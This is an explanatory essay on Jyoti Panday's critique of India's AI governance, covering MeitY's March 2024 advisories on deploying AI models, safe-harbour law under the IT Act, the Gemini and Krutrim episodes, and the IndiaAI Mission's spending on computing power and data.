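# Jyoti Panday on India's Regulation of AI and the IT Ministry's AI Advisories

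## Who Jyoti Panday is and how India's government regulates technology

Jyoti Panday is Regional Director for Asia at the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and writes about how the Indian state governs digital platforms, data and artificial intelligence. Her main writing on AI policy dates from March 2024. On 1 March, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent companies an advisory telling them to get permission before releasing certain AI models to Indian users. Panday argues that the government uses an internet law older than modern AI to gain control over AI companies. Her argument depends partly on why, under Indian law, a company would obey an advisory that no court can enforce.

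Before she worked on AI, Panday worked on the liability of intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content. She studied their role in protecting free expression as a programme officer at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, according to APrIGF's conference biography, *Jyoti Panday*. Tech Policy Press' profile *Jyoti Panday* also lists a post at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, a fellowship at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, and a 2017 UNESCO report on media freedom in Asia and the Pacific. She helped to develop the Manila Principles, which civil society groups published in 2015 as a model for liability law. Under the first two principles, the law should shield intermediaries from liability for other people's content, and nobody should force them to remove content without an order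 from a judicial authority. In 2024-25 she was one of ten Indian fellows in ORF America's *U.S.-India AI Fellowship Program*, alongside ten Americans. Another Indian fellow was a programme director of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's funding programme for AI.

Panday signed the post that comments most directly on the advisory, the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), which came out on 12 March. The same month, Panday and Mila T Samdub (2024) examined the government's plans for chips, computing power and data in *Promises and Pitfalls of India's AI Industrial Policy*, a chapter also online as *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* from the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. The post and the chapter both describe the advisory as it stood before MeitY replaced it on 15 March. A research paper of 31 August 2023, also under Panday's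 name, deals with India Stack, the country's shared identity and payment platforms. *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) contains comments that the Internet Governance Project filed with MeitY in February 2025 without a personal byline, so the arguments in it are the group's even where they resemble hers.

### The ministry and the think tank

MeitY leads on technology regulation. It drafts bills, writes the rules that implement India's internet law, and sends advisories to companies. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank and the successor to its Planning Commission, has no power to regulate and tries to set the agenda through strategies and principles, including the 2018 national AI strategy.

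Other government offices also influence regulation. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, drew on seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars. They expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to be highly influential, and the central bank and the telecoms regulator to matter within their own sectors.

### Statute, rules and advisories

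The Indian state can place duties on a technology company through a statute, through rules under that statute, or through an advisory. Each is easier for the government to adopt than the one before it and, at least formally, easier for a company to ignore.

Parliament makes statutes, and the most important one here is the Information Technology Act 2000, or IT Act, which MeitY has for some years proposed to replace with a Digital India Act. Both houses must approve a bill, but no law requires the government to consult the public first. According to the AI Now Institute chapter, Parliament passed the final text of India's 2023 data protection law without public consultation, although civil society groups had flagged problems during several years of consultation on earlier versions. Courts enforce statutes directly, and a company that breaks one faces the penalty set out in the statute. For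 example, Section 69A of the IT Act lets the government order the blocking of online content on grounds such as national security, and an intermediary that fails to comply risks a fine and up to seven years in prison for those responsible.

The IT Act lets the central government make rules that fill in the statute's details, and MeitY issues them by publishing them in the official gazette. Parliament does not vote on them beforehand. The government must lay the rules before both houses, which can amend or annul them, but they apply in the meantime. Rules can take effect quickly. MeitY published new rules on AI-made content on 10 February 2026, to take effect ten days later, according to Bar & Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* (2026).

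The government consults on rules more from policy and practice than from legal duty. In *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), a notice about a further set of draft rules, MeitY invited comments by 14 April and promised not to disclose them to anyone. Once in force, rules bind companies and courts apply them, provided the rules stay within the power the statute grants and respect the constitution. In September 2024, the Bombay High Court struck down an amendment that would have had a government unit identify false information about the government's business.

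A ministry can issue an advisory without a vote in Parliament and without having to publish a draft, and can use it to demand immediate action. The legal basis for advisories is weak, however. JSA (2024), an Indian law firm, pointed to a provision that lets MeitY issue guidance to publishers, but found it unclear whether that power extends to AI governance. The firm added that Indian courts have held in many judgments that advisories are not binding. A company that ignores one therefore breaks the law only if the same conduct also breaches the IT Act, the rules or another statute.

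The ministry still relies on advisories. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December that a MeitY advisory called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users whose content they affect. The advisory did not cover the separate blocking orders under section 69A.

### Safe harbour and its conditions

These notices carry practical weight because of section 79 of the IT Act, known as safe harbour, which protects intermediaries. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* gives the core of the legal definition: an intermediary is any person who receives, stores or sends material on behalf of someone else. Social networks, search engines and hosting companies are all intermediaries.

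Without section 79, a shopkeeper defamed in a user's video could try to sue the platform as well as the user, and a platform with hundreds of millions of users would face that risk many times a day. Section 79 removes most of the risk if the platform meets certain conditions. Broadly, the platform must not have started the transmission, chosen who receives it or altered its contents. It must carry out "due diligence", meaning the precautions that the government prescribes. It must also promptly remove unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2015 as a court order or a government notice.

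The government authorises particular officials to send such notices. In May 2026, for instance, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) gave its Joint Secretary for films this power. According to Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026), the government cut the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours to three in February 2026.

The due diligence duties are in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules of 2021, or IT Rules. Under Rule 3, intermediaries must publish terms of service that prohibit certain content and give users a way to complain. King Stubb & Kasiva, another Indian law firm, says platforms with more than five million registered users have extra duties, including active moderation and having the technical means to trace who first sent a message.

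Rule 3(1)(b) holds the list of content that intermediaries must tell users not to post, and must make reasonable efforts to keep off their services. Its main entries are:

- material that belongs to someone else, or that infringes a patent, trademark or copyright;
- obscene or pornographic material, and material that invades privacy, harasses people on the basis of gender or promotes enmity between religious or caste groups with intent to incite violence;
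- material that harms children;
- impersonation, and messages that mislead people about where they come from;
- misinformation that the sender spreads knowingly and intentionally;
- material that threatens India's unity, security, foreign relations or public order;
- computer viruses and similar code;
- anything else that violates a law in force.

Some of these entries restate crimes or well-settled civil wrongs. Others are much harder to apply, because Indian law has no general definition of misinformation and a platform cannot easily know what a sender intended. "Reasonable efforts" is also an open-ended standard, so a company cannot tell from Rule 3 whether a court would find that it had done enough.

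AI has widened this uncertainty. Since February 2026, the word "information" in these duties has expressly included synthetically generated information, the rules' term for AI-made or AI-altered content such as deepfakes. Intermediaries that offer tools for making such content must also warn users that unlawful use can lead to civil and criminal liability, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026). These changes settle what a platform must do when AI content passes through it, but not whether the company behind a chatbot is an intermediary.

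A chatbot composes its own answers, so it fits poorly into a definition of intermediaries based on storing and sending what others have written. Panday observed in March 2024 that the IT Rules did not explicitly include AI models among intermediaries or publishers. A lawyer whom Mohanty and Sahu quote said that the definitions were "being stretched too thin". In July 2026 the government told Parliament that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, as the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). An AI company therefore has to plan for two outcomes. It may have the duties of an intermediary and the protection that comes with them, or it may have no such protection and have to answer for its model's output under ordinary law.

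### Why companies follow advisories

An advisory shows a platform's lawyers how the ministry interprets the existing duties on which safe harbour depends, though it creates no new ones. The ministry cannot cancel the protection itself, because a court decides whether section 79 applies when someone sues or prosecutes the platform. But the company would find out whether it was protected only during the case, where the government might argue that the advisory had warned it.

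Adding a label or rewriting the terms of service is usually cheap for a large firm, but a firm that loses safe harbour has to answer in court for what its users post. Foreign Policy's *Modi Is Muzzling Big Tech* reported that local employees of companies that flout the 2021 rules also face the threat of jail. For most firms the cautious choice is to comply, even when their lawyers think the advisory has no legal force.

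Indian lawyers describe the practice in much the same way. *From Safe Harbour to Command-and-Control*, an article on the legal site Mondaq, says that platforms followed advisories "on a risk-management basis" and that no provision expressly made compliance a condition of safe harbour. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) puts more emphasis on platforms' freedom to contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. Both accounts can be right, because delay carried no penalty of its own, but a company that delayed still risked a court later finding its precautions inadequate.

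On 4 March 2024 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for IT, wrote on social media that unlawful content can bring criminal liability and loss of safe harbour. He suggested that platforms could reduce those risks by asking the government's permission before releasing AI systems, as King Stubb & Kasiva's *MeitY Issues AI Advisory for Large Platforms* (2024) recounts. The government has also challenged a company's status over matters other than AI. In September 2026 it questioned whether Meta counts as an intermediary for advertisements on its platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026).

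MeitY has since proposed to turn this indirect pressure into a legal duty. Rule 3(4) of its March 2026 draft would make compliance with the ministry's advisories, clarifications and guidelines on the IT Rules part of due diligence. Under the draft, each instrument would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and scope, and remain consistent with the IT Act, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026). ThePrint reported that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, objected that the Act's rule-making powers provide no legal basis for such instruments.

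In late August the provision was still a proposal, but a government official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring it into force separately from the rest of the draft (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). If it does, a platform that disregards an advisory will breach the IT Rules themselves, and its lawyers will have to show that the advisory went beyond the Act.

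## The March 2024 advisory, its revision and Panday's objections

MeitY issued an advisory against deepfakes in November 2023, and by March 2024 it was using another to control the release of AI models. According to Amber Sinha's *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024), the November advisory gave large social media companies 24 hours to remove a deepfake after the person affected complained. In December the ministry issued an advisory telling all intermediaries to explain clearly to users what Rule 3(1)(b) prohibits. CRN India's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* reprints the government's announcement, which presented the December advisory as the outcome of a month of talks between Chandrasekhar and the companies.

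Sources differ on the day. JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) gives 23 December, but 26 December is almost certainly right. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology gives that date in its advisory of 1 March, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), as does SCC Online in *Advisory against AI-Deepfakes* (2023), published on 28 December.

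In late February 2024 a user of the social network X drew attention to an answer by Gemini, Google's chatbot, about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Gemini's answer was that critics had accused Modi of policies that some experts would call fascist. To a similar question about Ukraine's president, it replied that the matter was complex and contested. Scroll.in's *Only ‘large platforms’ need Centre’s permission to deploy certain AI products* (2024) reports that a journalist called Gemini "downright malicious" and urged the government to take note. Chandrasekhar replied that the answer violated Rule 3(1)(b) and several provisions of the criminal code. (Panday's post attributes the word "malicious" to the minister, but in Scroll.in's account it is the journalist's.)

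*Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment*, a news report, pointed out that it was unclear which of the rule's eleven categories the minister had in mind. The misinformation category looks closest, but it covers only deliberate falsehoods, and Gemini was describing critics' accusations.

MeitY issued its AI advisory about a week later, on 1 March. The next day Chandrasekhar said that calling Gemini unreliable and under trial was no excuse to escape prosecution, according to Rediff's *India Mandates AI Approval, Labeling*. The advisory's most disputed clause required companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI to users in India.

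Start-up founders objected at once. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms, not start-ups, had to seek permission. He called the process an "insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue. The same day Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for IT, said that the advisory was aimed at social media companies and was not binding (AZB & Partners, *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement*, 2024). MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March.

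According to MyInd's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024), the ministry sent the December advisory and both March texts to the same eight recipients: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snapchat, Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI), and ShareChat, the only Indian recipient.

### The two March texts

The table compares the 1 March text with the revised version, as AZB & Partners, JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) and press reports describe it.

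| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Companies need explicit permission to offer under-tested or unreliable AI | No such requirement |
| Labelling | Companies must also label the output as possibly unreliable before release | Same duty, now the main condition for release |
| Consent pop-up | Companies may use one to warn users | Companies may use one or an equivalent |
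| Unlawful content | AI tools must not let users share content that breaks Rule 3(1)(b), or otherwise violate the IT Act | Same, with other Indian laws added |
| Bias and elections | Services must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the electoral process | Same |
| Metadata | Companies label or tag potential deepfakes and misinformation so that the tag can reveal their source, including the "first originator" | Companies label or tag such content as AI-made, and the tag must identify any user or computer that changes it |
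| Report to MeitY | Within 15 days | No report |

Both versions took effect immediately. The ministry dropped the report one day before companies had to file it.

Accounts differ on whether the revised metadata clause kept the words "first originator". MyInd reports that they were removed, while the compliance summary in Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* still includes them. They were probably removed, since MyInd quotes the new clause directly and AZB & Partners' summary does not mention originators. The new clause is not much milder, however, because a platform must still be able to trace the people who alter AI-made content.

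Some of the remaining duties are hard to carry out. Neither version of the advisory defines bias, and Tripathy (2024) points out in *Analysis* that many Indian languages give nouns a gender, so bias checks that work in English may not work in them. JSA found no guidance on what form a label should take. The firm also thought the consent pop-up requirement was confused, because these pop-ups are meant to get a user's agreement and the ministry wanted to use them to give a warning.

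### Two products under test

Suppose a social network with fifty million Indian users wants to add a chatbot to its app. A start-up has fine-tuned another company's language model (trained it further on the start-up's own data) to answer farmers' questions in Hindi. Both products are still being tested.

Under the 1 March text, the network had to wait for the government's permission. Tripathy notes that MeitY had not explained how to apply or what information to supply, and that India had no testing standard or certification for such tools. The company could not have known how much testing was enough. Even with permission, it would have had to label the chatbot's answers as fallible and tag any output that could be used as misinformation.

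The start-up's lawyers would have found it harder to tell whether the advisory applied, because MeitY had addressed it to "all intermediaries / platforms", with no exception for small firms. Chandrasekhar's post on X exempted start-ups, but a post cannot amend an official document, and Indian internet law does not define a "platform" or identify which start-ups he meant. The lawyers could also have argued that the company was not an intermediary, because its model writes the answers itself. If the start-up had supplied its model to the social network, the exemption would have helped little, since the network would have needed permission to deploy the model.

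Under the 15 March text, both companies can launch once they add a label. The Indian Express' *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching ‘untested’ AI* quotes the revised clause, which also covers "further development on such models". That seems to describe fine-tuning. If the original model counts as unreliable, the start-up may need to label its own version even after testing it thoroughly.

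Labels are cheap, but Tripathy expected metadata tagging to be slow and expensive, which would be harder on the start-up than on the network. Tripathy also expected intermediaries to pass their obligations on to the developers who supply them by demanding warranties, audits and promises to cover losses. A start-up could then have most of the network's duties by contract, despite what the minister had said about exemptions.

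### Whether the IT Rules cover AI models

Panday published her objections in an Internet Governance Project post on 12 March, three days before the revision. She questioned whether the government's interpretation of the IT Rules would hold up, since the rules do not explicitly cover AI models, and she thought a court challenge was possible.

This argument is good for a company whose product is the model itself, but weaker for a social network, which is an intermediary whatever software it runs. The clause on unlawful content concerns what a service lets its users do with AI, so MeitY did not need to show that the AI was also an intermediary. Tripathy regards that clause as an application of Rule 3 and even treats ChatGPT as an intermediary.

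A more basic problem with the permission requirement, for social networks as much as for AI developers, was that MeitY had cited no law allowing it to demand approval before a launch, as Sinha noted on 6 March. Tripathy thought the requirement was arguably an overreach for the same reason, and The Quint also doubted that the IT Act allowed it.

Chandrasekhar's description of permission as insurance does not solve the problem. Sinha asked what law would let the government protect a platform that had broken the rules, and why start-ups should go without that protection if it was worth having. A permit from MeitY also might not stop a consumer from suing.

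MeitY removed the best reason to go to court when it withdrew the requirement, but its legal authority to issue the other clauses remains in doubt. AZB & Partners considered the revised advisory non-binding, partly because MeitY had not issued it under an applicable provision of the IT Act. The clause on bias looks the most vulnerable, because Rule 3(1)(b) contains no general prohibition of bias that the ministry could claim to be explaining.

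### Start-ups and the size of a company

Panday was right that the advisory did not contain the exemption for start-ups, and the revision did not add it. AZB & Partners found none of the ministers' clarifications in the revised text. JSA thought the revision had extended the duties from large platforms to all platforms, but the 1 March text already applied to all platforms, and only the ministers had said it was limited to large ones. The uncertainty matters less now, because a start-up that wrongly thinks it is exempt would fail to add a label or tag, whereas under the 1 March text it would have launched without a permit.

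Panday also argued that a test based only on company size could hinder competition and does nothing to reduce the harms of AI. Her objections to the missing exemption and to the exemption itself are consistent, because the first concerns legal certainty and the second concerns policy. But her post does not explain how exempting small companies would hurt competition. Start-ups had complained of the opposite, and Sinha quotes their fear that only "giant corporations" could afford the testing and approval. An exemption would have addressed that complaint.

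An exemption could still distort the market if it held back a large foreign service while an Indian competitor released an equally unreliable product. Panday probably meant something like this, because she gives an Indian example next. A threshold might also discourage a successful start-up from growing past it.

Her point about harm is stronger. A company's size is a poor guide to how reliable its model is or how dangerous the model's mistakes are. A small company's model can invent facts or produce deepfakes as easily as a large one's, and a little-known chatbot that gives wrong medical advice may do more damage than a popular one that gets a film's release date wrong. Size does affect how many people see the result, which is a reason to watch large platforms more closely, and the IT Rules already give them extra duties.

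The competition argument is much weaker without the permission requirement. On paper, the remaining duties apply to companies of every size, and small companies may now have more reason to complain about the cost of metadata than about an unfair exemption.

### Krutrim and Gemini

Panday's Indian example is Krutrim, a family of multilingual models from the ride-hailing company Ola. Krutrim attracted interest as a home-grown alternative to ChatGPT, but users soon found that some of its answers were inaccurate or invented. The AI Now Institute chapter cites a news story about a Krutrim answer that said Hillary Clinton had defeated Donald Trump in 2014, and reports suggesting that Krutrim might be a repackaged OpenAI product.

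In her post, Panday says only that Krutrim's failures received less attention than Gemini's. In the chapter, she and Samdub go further and write that Indian language models have not faced the same regulatory scrutiny as global companies' models.

The evidence for unequal treatment is mixed. Grover (2024), in *Govt nod, user consent must for GenAI models*, named Krutrim alongside Gemini and ChatGPT among the services that would need to comply, but Krutrim's developer was not among the advisory's eight recipients. This omission does not necessarily show favouritism towards an Indian company, since the recipients included another Indian company, ShareChat. MyInd describes all eight as large social media intermediaries, so Krutrim had no obvious place among them, and the list covered OpenAI only through Microsoft and LinkedIn.

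The two episodes also differed in ways other than the developer's nationality, and any of these could explain the minister's reaction. Google is far larger than Krutrim's developer, and Gemini's answer was about a serving prime minister shortly before an election, while Krutrim's best-known mistake was about American politics. Better evidence of favouritism would be an Indian chatbot that gave Gemini's answer about Modi and escaped criticism, or a foreign one that drew a minister's anger over a harmless factual error, but Panday gives no example of either.

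The simpler explanation is that Gemini's answer was politically sensitive. That does little to defend the government, which had justified the advisory as protection against unreliable AI. Krutrim's answer about Clinton was plainly false, while Gemini had repeated a contested political judgment, yet it was Gemini that a minister accused of breaking the law. The comparison therefore gives little support to a charge of protectionism, but it does support Panday's suspicion that the government wanted to influence what chatbots tell Indians about politics.

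### Control over foreign companies before an election

Most broadly, Panday claimed that the government was tightening its hold on foreign technology companies ahead of the 2024 general election. She argued that the permission requirement let the government "strategically exert control" over AI in India, and compared the requirement with official pressure on Netflix and Amazon Prime over "vulgar" content. She also reported that technologists and industry experts had warned of a new "license-raj", a reference to the permits with which Indian governments controlled private industry until the reforms of the early 1990s.

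That warning fit the 1 March text, because a company has little protection against a refusal on political grounds when a ministry publishes no criteria for a permit. Tripathy contrasts the requirement with the American executive order of October 2023, which required AI developers to disclose safety test results to the government but did not require a licence.

The timing supports Panday, as does the list of mostly foreign recipients. But the ministry's work on deepfakes had begun before the Gemini episode. AZB & Partners cite media reports that the March advisories grew out of discussions about the planned Digital India Act, and MeitY had already indicated that it might amend Rule 3(1)(b) to deal with AI. The Gemini episode may have determined the advisory's timing and harshness without being the only reason for it. Tripathy reads the clause on elections as an ordinary measure against misinformation,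 which the IT Rules already prohibited.

The revision is the best evidence against a plan to control chatbots through permits. MeitY gave up the power to require permits in March, a month before the election began, which would be odd if the government had meant to decide which foreign models Indians could use during the campaign. But the revised advisory kept the clauses on bias and elections and the warning about prosecution, and those alone might lead a cautious company to restrict its chatbot's political answers.

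Panday also thought that tighter control might push companies towards other countries, although she acknowledged that India's huge market attracts them. In May 2024, Karthik Nachiappan wrote in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that uncertainty had not deterred investors. His main example was Nvidia's partnerships with the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Tata. Nvidia announced those in September 2023, before the advisory, so they cannot show how companies reacted to it.

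### Why the ministry changed course

Nachiappan, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore, saw the reversal as a sign of the government's "nimbleness and agility". He thought MeitY had returned responsibility to AI companies and would step in as problems arose. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly called the ministry's approach "rather balanced".

MeitY corrected the advisory quickly, in two weeks, but Nachiappan himself criticised the first version for failing to identify its targets, define an unreliable model or explain what would happen to companies that ignored it. MeitY could have found these problems by showing companies a draft. Some of them remain, since the revised text still does not define "unreliable" or "under-tested". The episode shows that the ministry listens when industry protests, which is less impressive than being agile.

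Before the reversal, Sinha recalled a draft encryption policy that the government published in 2015 and withdrew within a month, blaming a junior officer. An official gave Mohanty and Sahu a different excuse for the March advisory, suggesting that it came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. This would fit the ministry's stated preference for light-touch regulation. But it is also a convenient explanation for an embarrassing document, and it rests on one anonymous official who did not publicly name the agency. A MeitY scientist signed the advisory, and Chandrasekhar defended it in public.

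If the official was right, Panday saw more strategy in MeitY's actions than there was. Her concern about state control would remain, and might grow, because an agency outside the ministry would have been able to impose a permit system that the ministry did not want.

Mohanty and Sahu described the revised advisory as still in force in November 2024. MeitY also cited it, along with the December 2023 advisory, in a later notice to platforms, according to Mondaq's *New MeitY advisory seeks prompt removal of prohibited content from platforms*.

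## The IndiaAI Mission and the state as promoter of AI

MeitY was preparing to fund Indian AI models while it was trying to control the release of AI models. Modi announced the IndiaAI Mission in December 2023, at a New Delhi summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body. The cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024, six days after the first March advisory, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. That is 103.7 billion rupees, or about 1.25 billion dollars at the time. A division of Digital India Corporation, a company under MeitY, runs the programme.

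The mission has seven parts. Their purposes in the table come from the cabinet announcement, and their five-year allocations come from the ministry's reply to the upper house of Parliament in Rajya Sabha's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024). Overheads take up another 1%.

| Part | Purpose | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | At least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations | 4,563 | 44% |
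| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models, meaning large models that others can adapt | 1,971 | 19% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,943 | 19% |
| FutureSkills | University courses and training labs | 883 | 9% |
| Application Development | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets Platform | One place to obtain non-personal data | 200 | 2% |
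| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible AI | 20 | 0.2% |

Panday and Samdub examined the December announcement and the proposals behind it, not this budget. They found the policy "more reactive than strategic" and doubted that it would do much for Indian AI.

### Computing power

The official aim was "sovereign AI". Chandrasekhar said it was not enough for India to have a thriving AI industry if Google and Meta might be driving it. The government therefore wanted domestic computing power that Indian start-ups and researchers could use.

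Its first attempt was AIRAWAT, a state-owned supercomputer in Pune that opened in 2023. The government followed a Japanese model and put the machine in a single facility, so that users would not depend on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. Panday and Samdub thought AIRAWAT's prices were competitive and that it could help start-ups struggling to get any computing time. But it had only 656 GPUs, while the machines on which Meta and Microsoft trained their models had more than ten thousand each. AIRAWAT's GPUs also came from Nvidia, so the state still relied on a foreign supplier.

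MeitY then proposed building a cluster of 25,000 GPUs with private companies. Panday and Samdub expected this to leave the existing distribution of power largely in place. They cite criticism of a similar American plan, but evidence from the Indian market also supports their view. The companies preparing to offer GPUs on a large scale, such as Reliance, Tata and the data centre firm Yotta, were buying them from Nvidia. Vaishnaw admitted that India could not make its own GPUs. The country had a fifth of the world's chip designers, but nearly all of them worked for foreign companies.

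The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, was less worried about private suppliers. It noted that Meta alone planned to acquire 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs that year, and suggested that India use private capacity and focus on smaller models for particular uses. This approach is sensible if the goal is useful software, but it does not give India control over the hardware.

### Data platforms and language models

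The government planned to make public records available for AI development. Departments would put anonymised data on a shared platform, with common formats and licences, and companies would use it to build products. Chandrasekhar said that only Indian start-ups would have access, which would have made the data a subsidy for domestic industry.

Panday and Samdub object that the state bears the cost of such platforms while private companies take much of the benefit. They also think that companies built on subsidised data may replace imports in India but are unlikely to succeed abroad. Their prediction about exports is weaker than their objection about costs, because a company can train a model on cheap Indian data and sell it anywhere.

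They describe data platforms and applications as the priorities of India's AI policy, but the cabinet gave datasets only 2% of the mission's budget. Sahdev (2026) criticises this imbalance in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, arguing that computing gets cheaper without government help, while good data in Indian languages does not appear by itself.

MeitY's separate Bhashini programme supplies start-ups with language data for translation and voice tools. The potential market is large, since India has 122 major languages and many people who cannot read well. Panday and Samdub see the commercial logic but point out that most Indian language models in early 2024 were adaptations of foreign ones. For example, the start-up Sarvam AI had built its Hindi model, OpenHathi, on Meta's architecture. Google was also a major contributor to Bhashini's speech data.

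They also object that the policy has little to do with how Indian technology companies make money. They cite a survey of more than seventy generative AI start-ups, in which 30% worked on code and data and only 21% on text and chatbots. Large companies such as Infosys and Wipro sell services to businesses abroad, and AI could automate much of that work. Panday and Samdub found almost no plan for this in a policy built around farmers, patients and schools, though they acknowledge that language models may be an exception.

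### The precedent of India Stack

Panday had already studied India Stack, an earlier partnership between the state and technology companies. It includes Aadhaar, the biometric identity scheme, and the Unified Payments Interface, through which banks and apps transfer money. The government promotes India Stack as digital public infrastructure, on which any company can build services.

In *India Stack*, Panday (2023) argues that the state supports these systems more to extend its authority over data, markets and technology than to correct a market failure. She traces the method to the 1950s, when India had little private capital. The state invested in important industries, used regulation to help chosen companies, and created demand by buying their products. She argues that with India Stack, the state put "hand-picked national champions" in charge of functions the digital economy needs. According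 to the Internet Governance Project's summary of the study, private companies in turn used the state's reach to grow quickly.

On this view, state control and private profit can grow together. A government that decides who may use a database gains power over companies, even when it does so to give some of them a commercial advantage. Panday and Samdub apply the same reasoning to the AI data platforms and cite the India Stack study for a fuller critique.

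The comparison works better for data than for computing power. The Indian state issues Aadhaar numbers and holds vast administrative records, so it can set the terms on which companies use them, but it has much less leverage over Nvidia. A payment system also becomes more useful as more people join, whereas a start-up gains little when its competitors use the same GPUs. Panday and Samdub doubted that a model that had worked for identity and payments had much to offer AI.

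### Promoter, supplier and regulator

Panday and Samdub's best example of mixed motives is the National Data Management Office, which MeitY proposed in a 2022 draft policy. The office would operate the data exchange. It would also set standards, audit departments, and govern how they collect, process, store and share data.

Suppose a hospital department offers records without patients' names, and a start-up wants them for a diagnostic tool. Someone might still identify patients by combining the records with other data. The office that runs the data exchange has a reason to release the records, because a busy exchange looks successful and may earn fees, but the exchange's regulator may have to refuse. If one office does both jobs, nobody outside it is responsible for checking whether it released the records too readily.

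Panday and Samdub see a similar conflict across the government. It wants companies to use more data, and it passed a data protection law with broad exemptions for itself and for companies. They also argue that officials treat public trust as a matter of persuading people to accept AI. For example, NITI Aayog recommended strong legal safeguards for a facial recognition system at Indian airports, but the government kept promoting the system without implementing them.

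The cabinet's version of the datasets platform is narrower than the earlier proposals because it covers only non-personal data, which reduces the risk to privacy if departments anonymise their records well. But the mission also gave MeitY more conflicting roles, and the ministry now subsidises AI companies and funds their models as well as regulating them. The safety budget is 0.2% of the total, about a fifth of the overheads budget. None of this proves that MeitY is lenient with companies it funds, and the Krutrim episode is poor evidence that it is. The conflict of interest is still real, and an independent regulator would be the obvious remedy.

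### The case for sharing computing power

The government answers the charge of private benefit by arguing that, without public help, a few corporations would decide who gets to innovate. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, argued this in a February 2026 paper. A researcher at a provincial university cannot buy thousands of GPUs, and a start-up paying cloud bills in dollars may run out of money before it has a product.

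In *Towards AI sovereignty*, Vipra (2025), a technology policy researcher who thanks Samdub for comments on the article, agrees that India's AI policy as a whole is reactive and fragmented, but makes an exception for computing power. In Vipra's account, MeitY replaced its plan to procure a GPU cluster with a subsidy after a real debate about which would work better. With the subsidy, companies could choose the chips they needed, and the state would not have to guess.

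But Vipra also warns that the public could carry the risks of AI development while private companies keep the rewards, and suggests that the government consider taking shares in the companies it supports. The government may already have begun to do so. The website veda.ng cites press reports that Sarvam received a subsidy of 98.68 crore rupees towards the use of 4,096 H100s for six months, on terms that could give the government a stake of 1-2%. Shares would return some of the profit to the public, but they would also give the government a financial interest in a company that MeitY regulates. Addressing one of Panday and Samdub's objections could therefore make another worse.

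### GPUs without enough users

Under the scheme MeitY adopted, private cloud companies bid to supply GPUs and keep ownership of them. The government pays part of the bill for approved users, including start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. MeitY announced more than 34,000 GPUs in *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). By March 2026 the total was 38,231, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). That is nearly four times the cabinet's target and more than the 25,000 in the proposal Panday and Samdub discussed.

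Prices are low too, though not as low as the official figure of 65 rupees an hour suggests. In May 2025 the lowest on-demand bids were 153 rupees an hour for an H100 and 323 for Nvidia's newer B200. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported an average winning bid of about 115 rupees after three rounds. A subsidy of 40%, the share in the Sarvam deal, would bring that down to 69 rupees, so the official price is probably an average after subsidy. With the same subsidy, even an H100 would cost around a dollar an hour, compared with a world price that the Press Information Bureau had put at $2.50 to $3.

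Panday and Samdub wrote when demand for GPUs far exceeded supply. In the mission's scheme, supply now exceeds demand. According to an IndiaAI letter reported by the Economic Times and cited by veda.ng, 7,418 of 33,099 GPUs (22%) were in use. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. By August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, enough to keep all the GPUs busy for about ten days. That total apparently excludes the largest model builders, since Sarvam's reported allocation alone is about 18 million hours.

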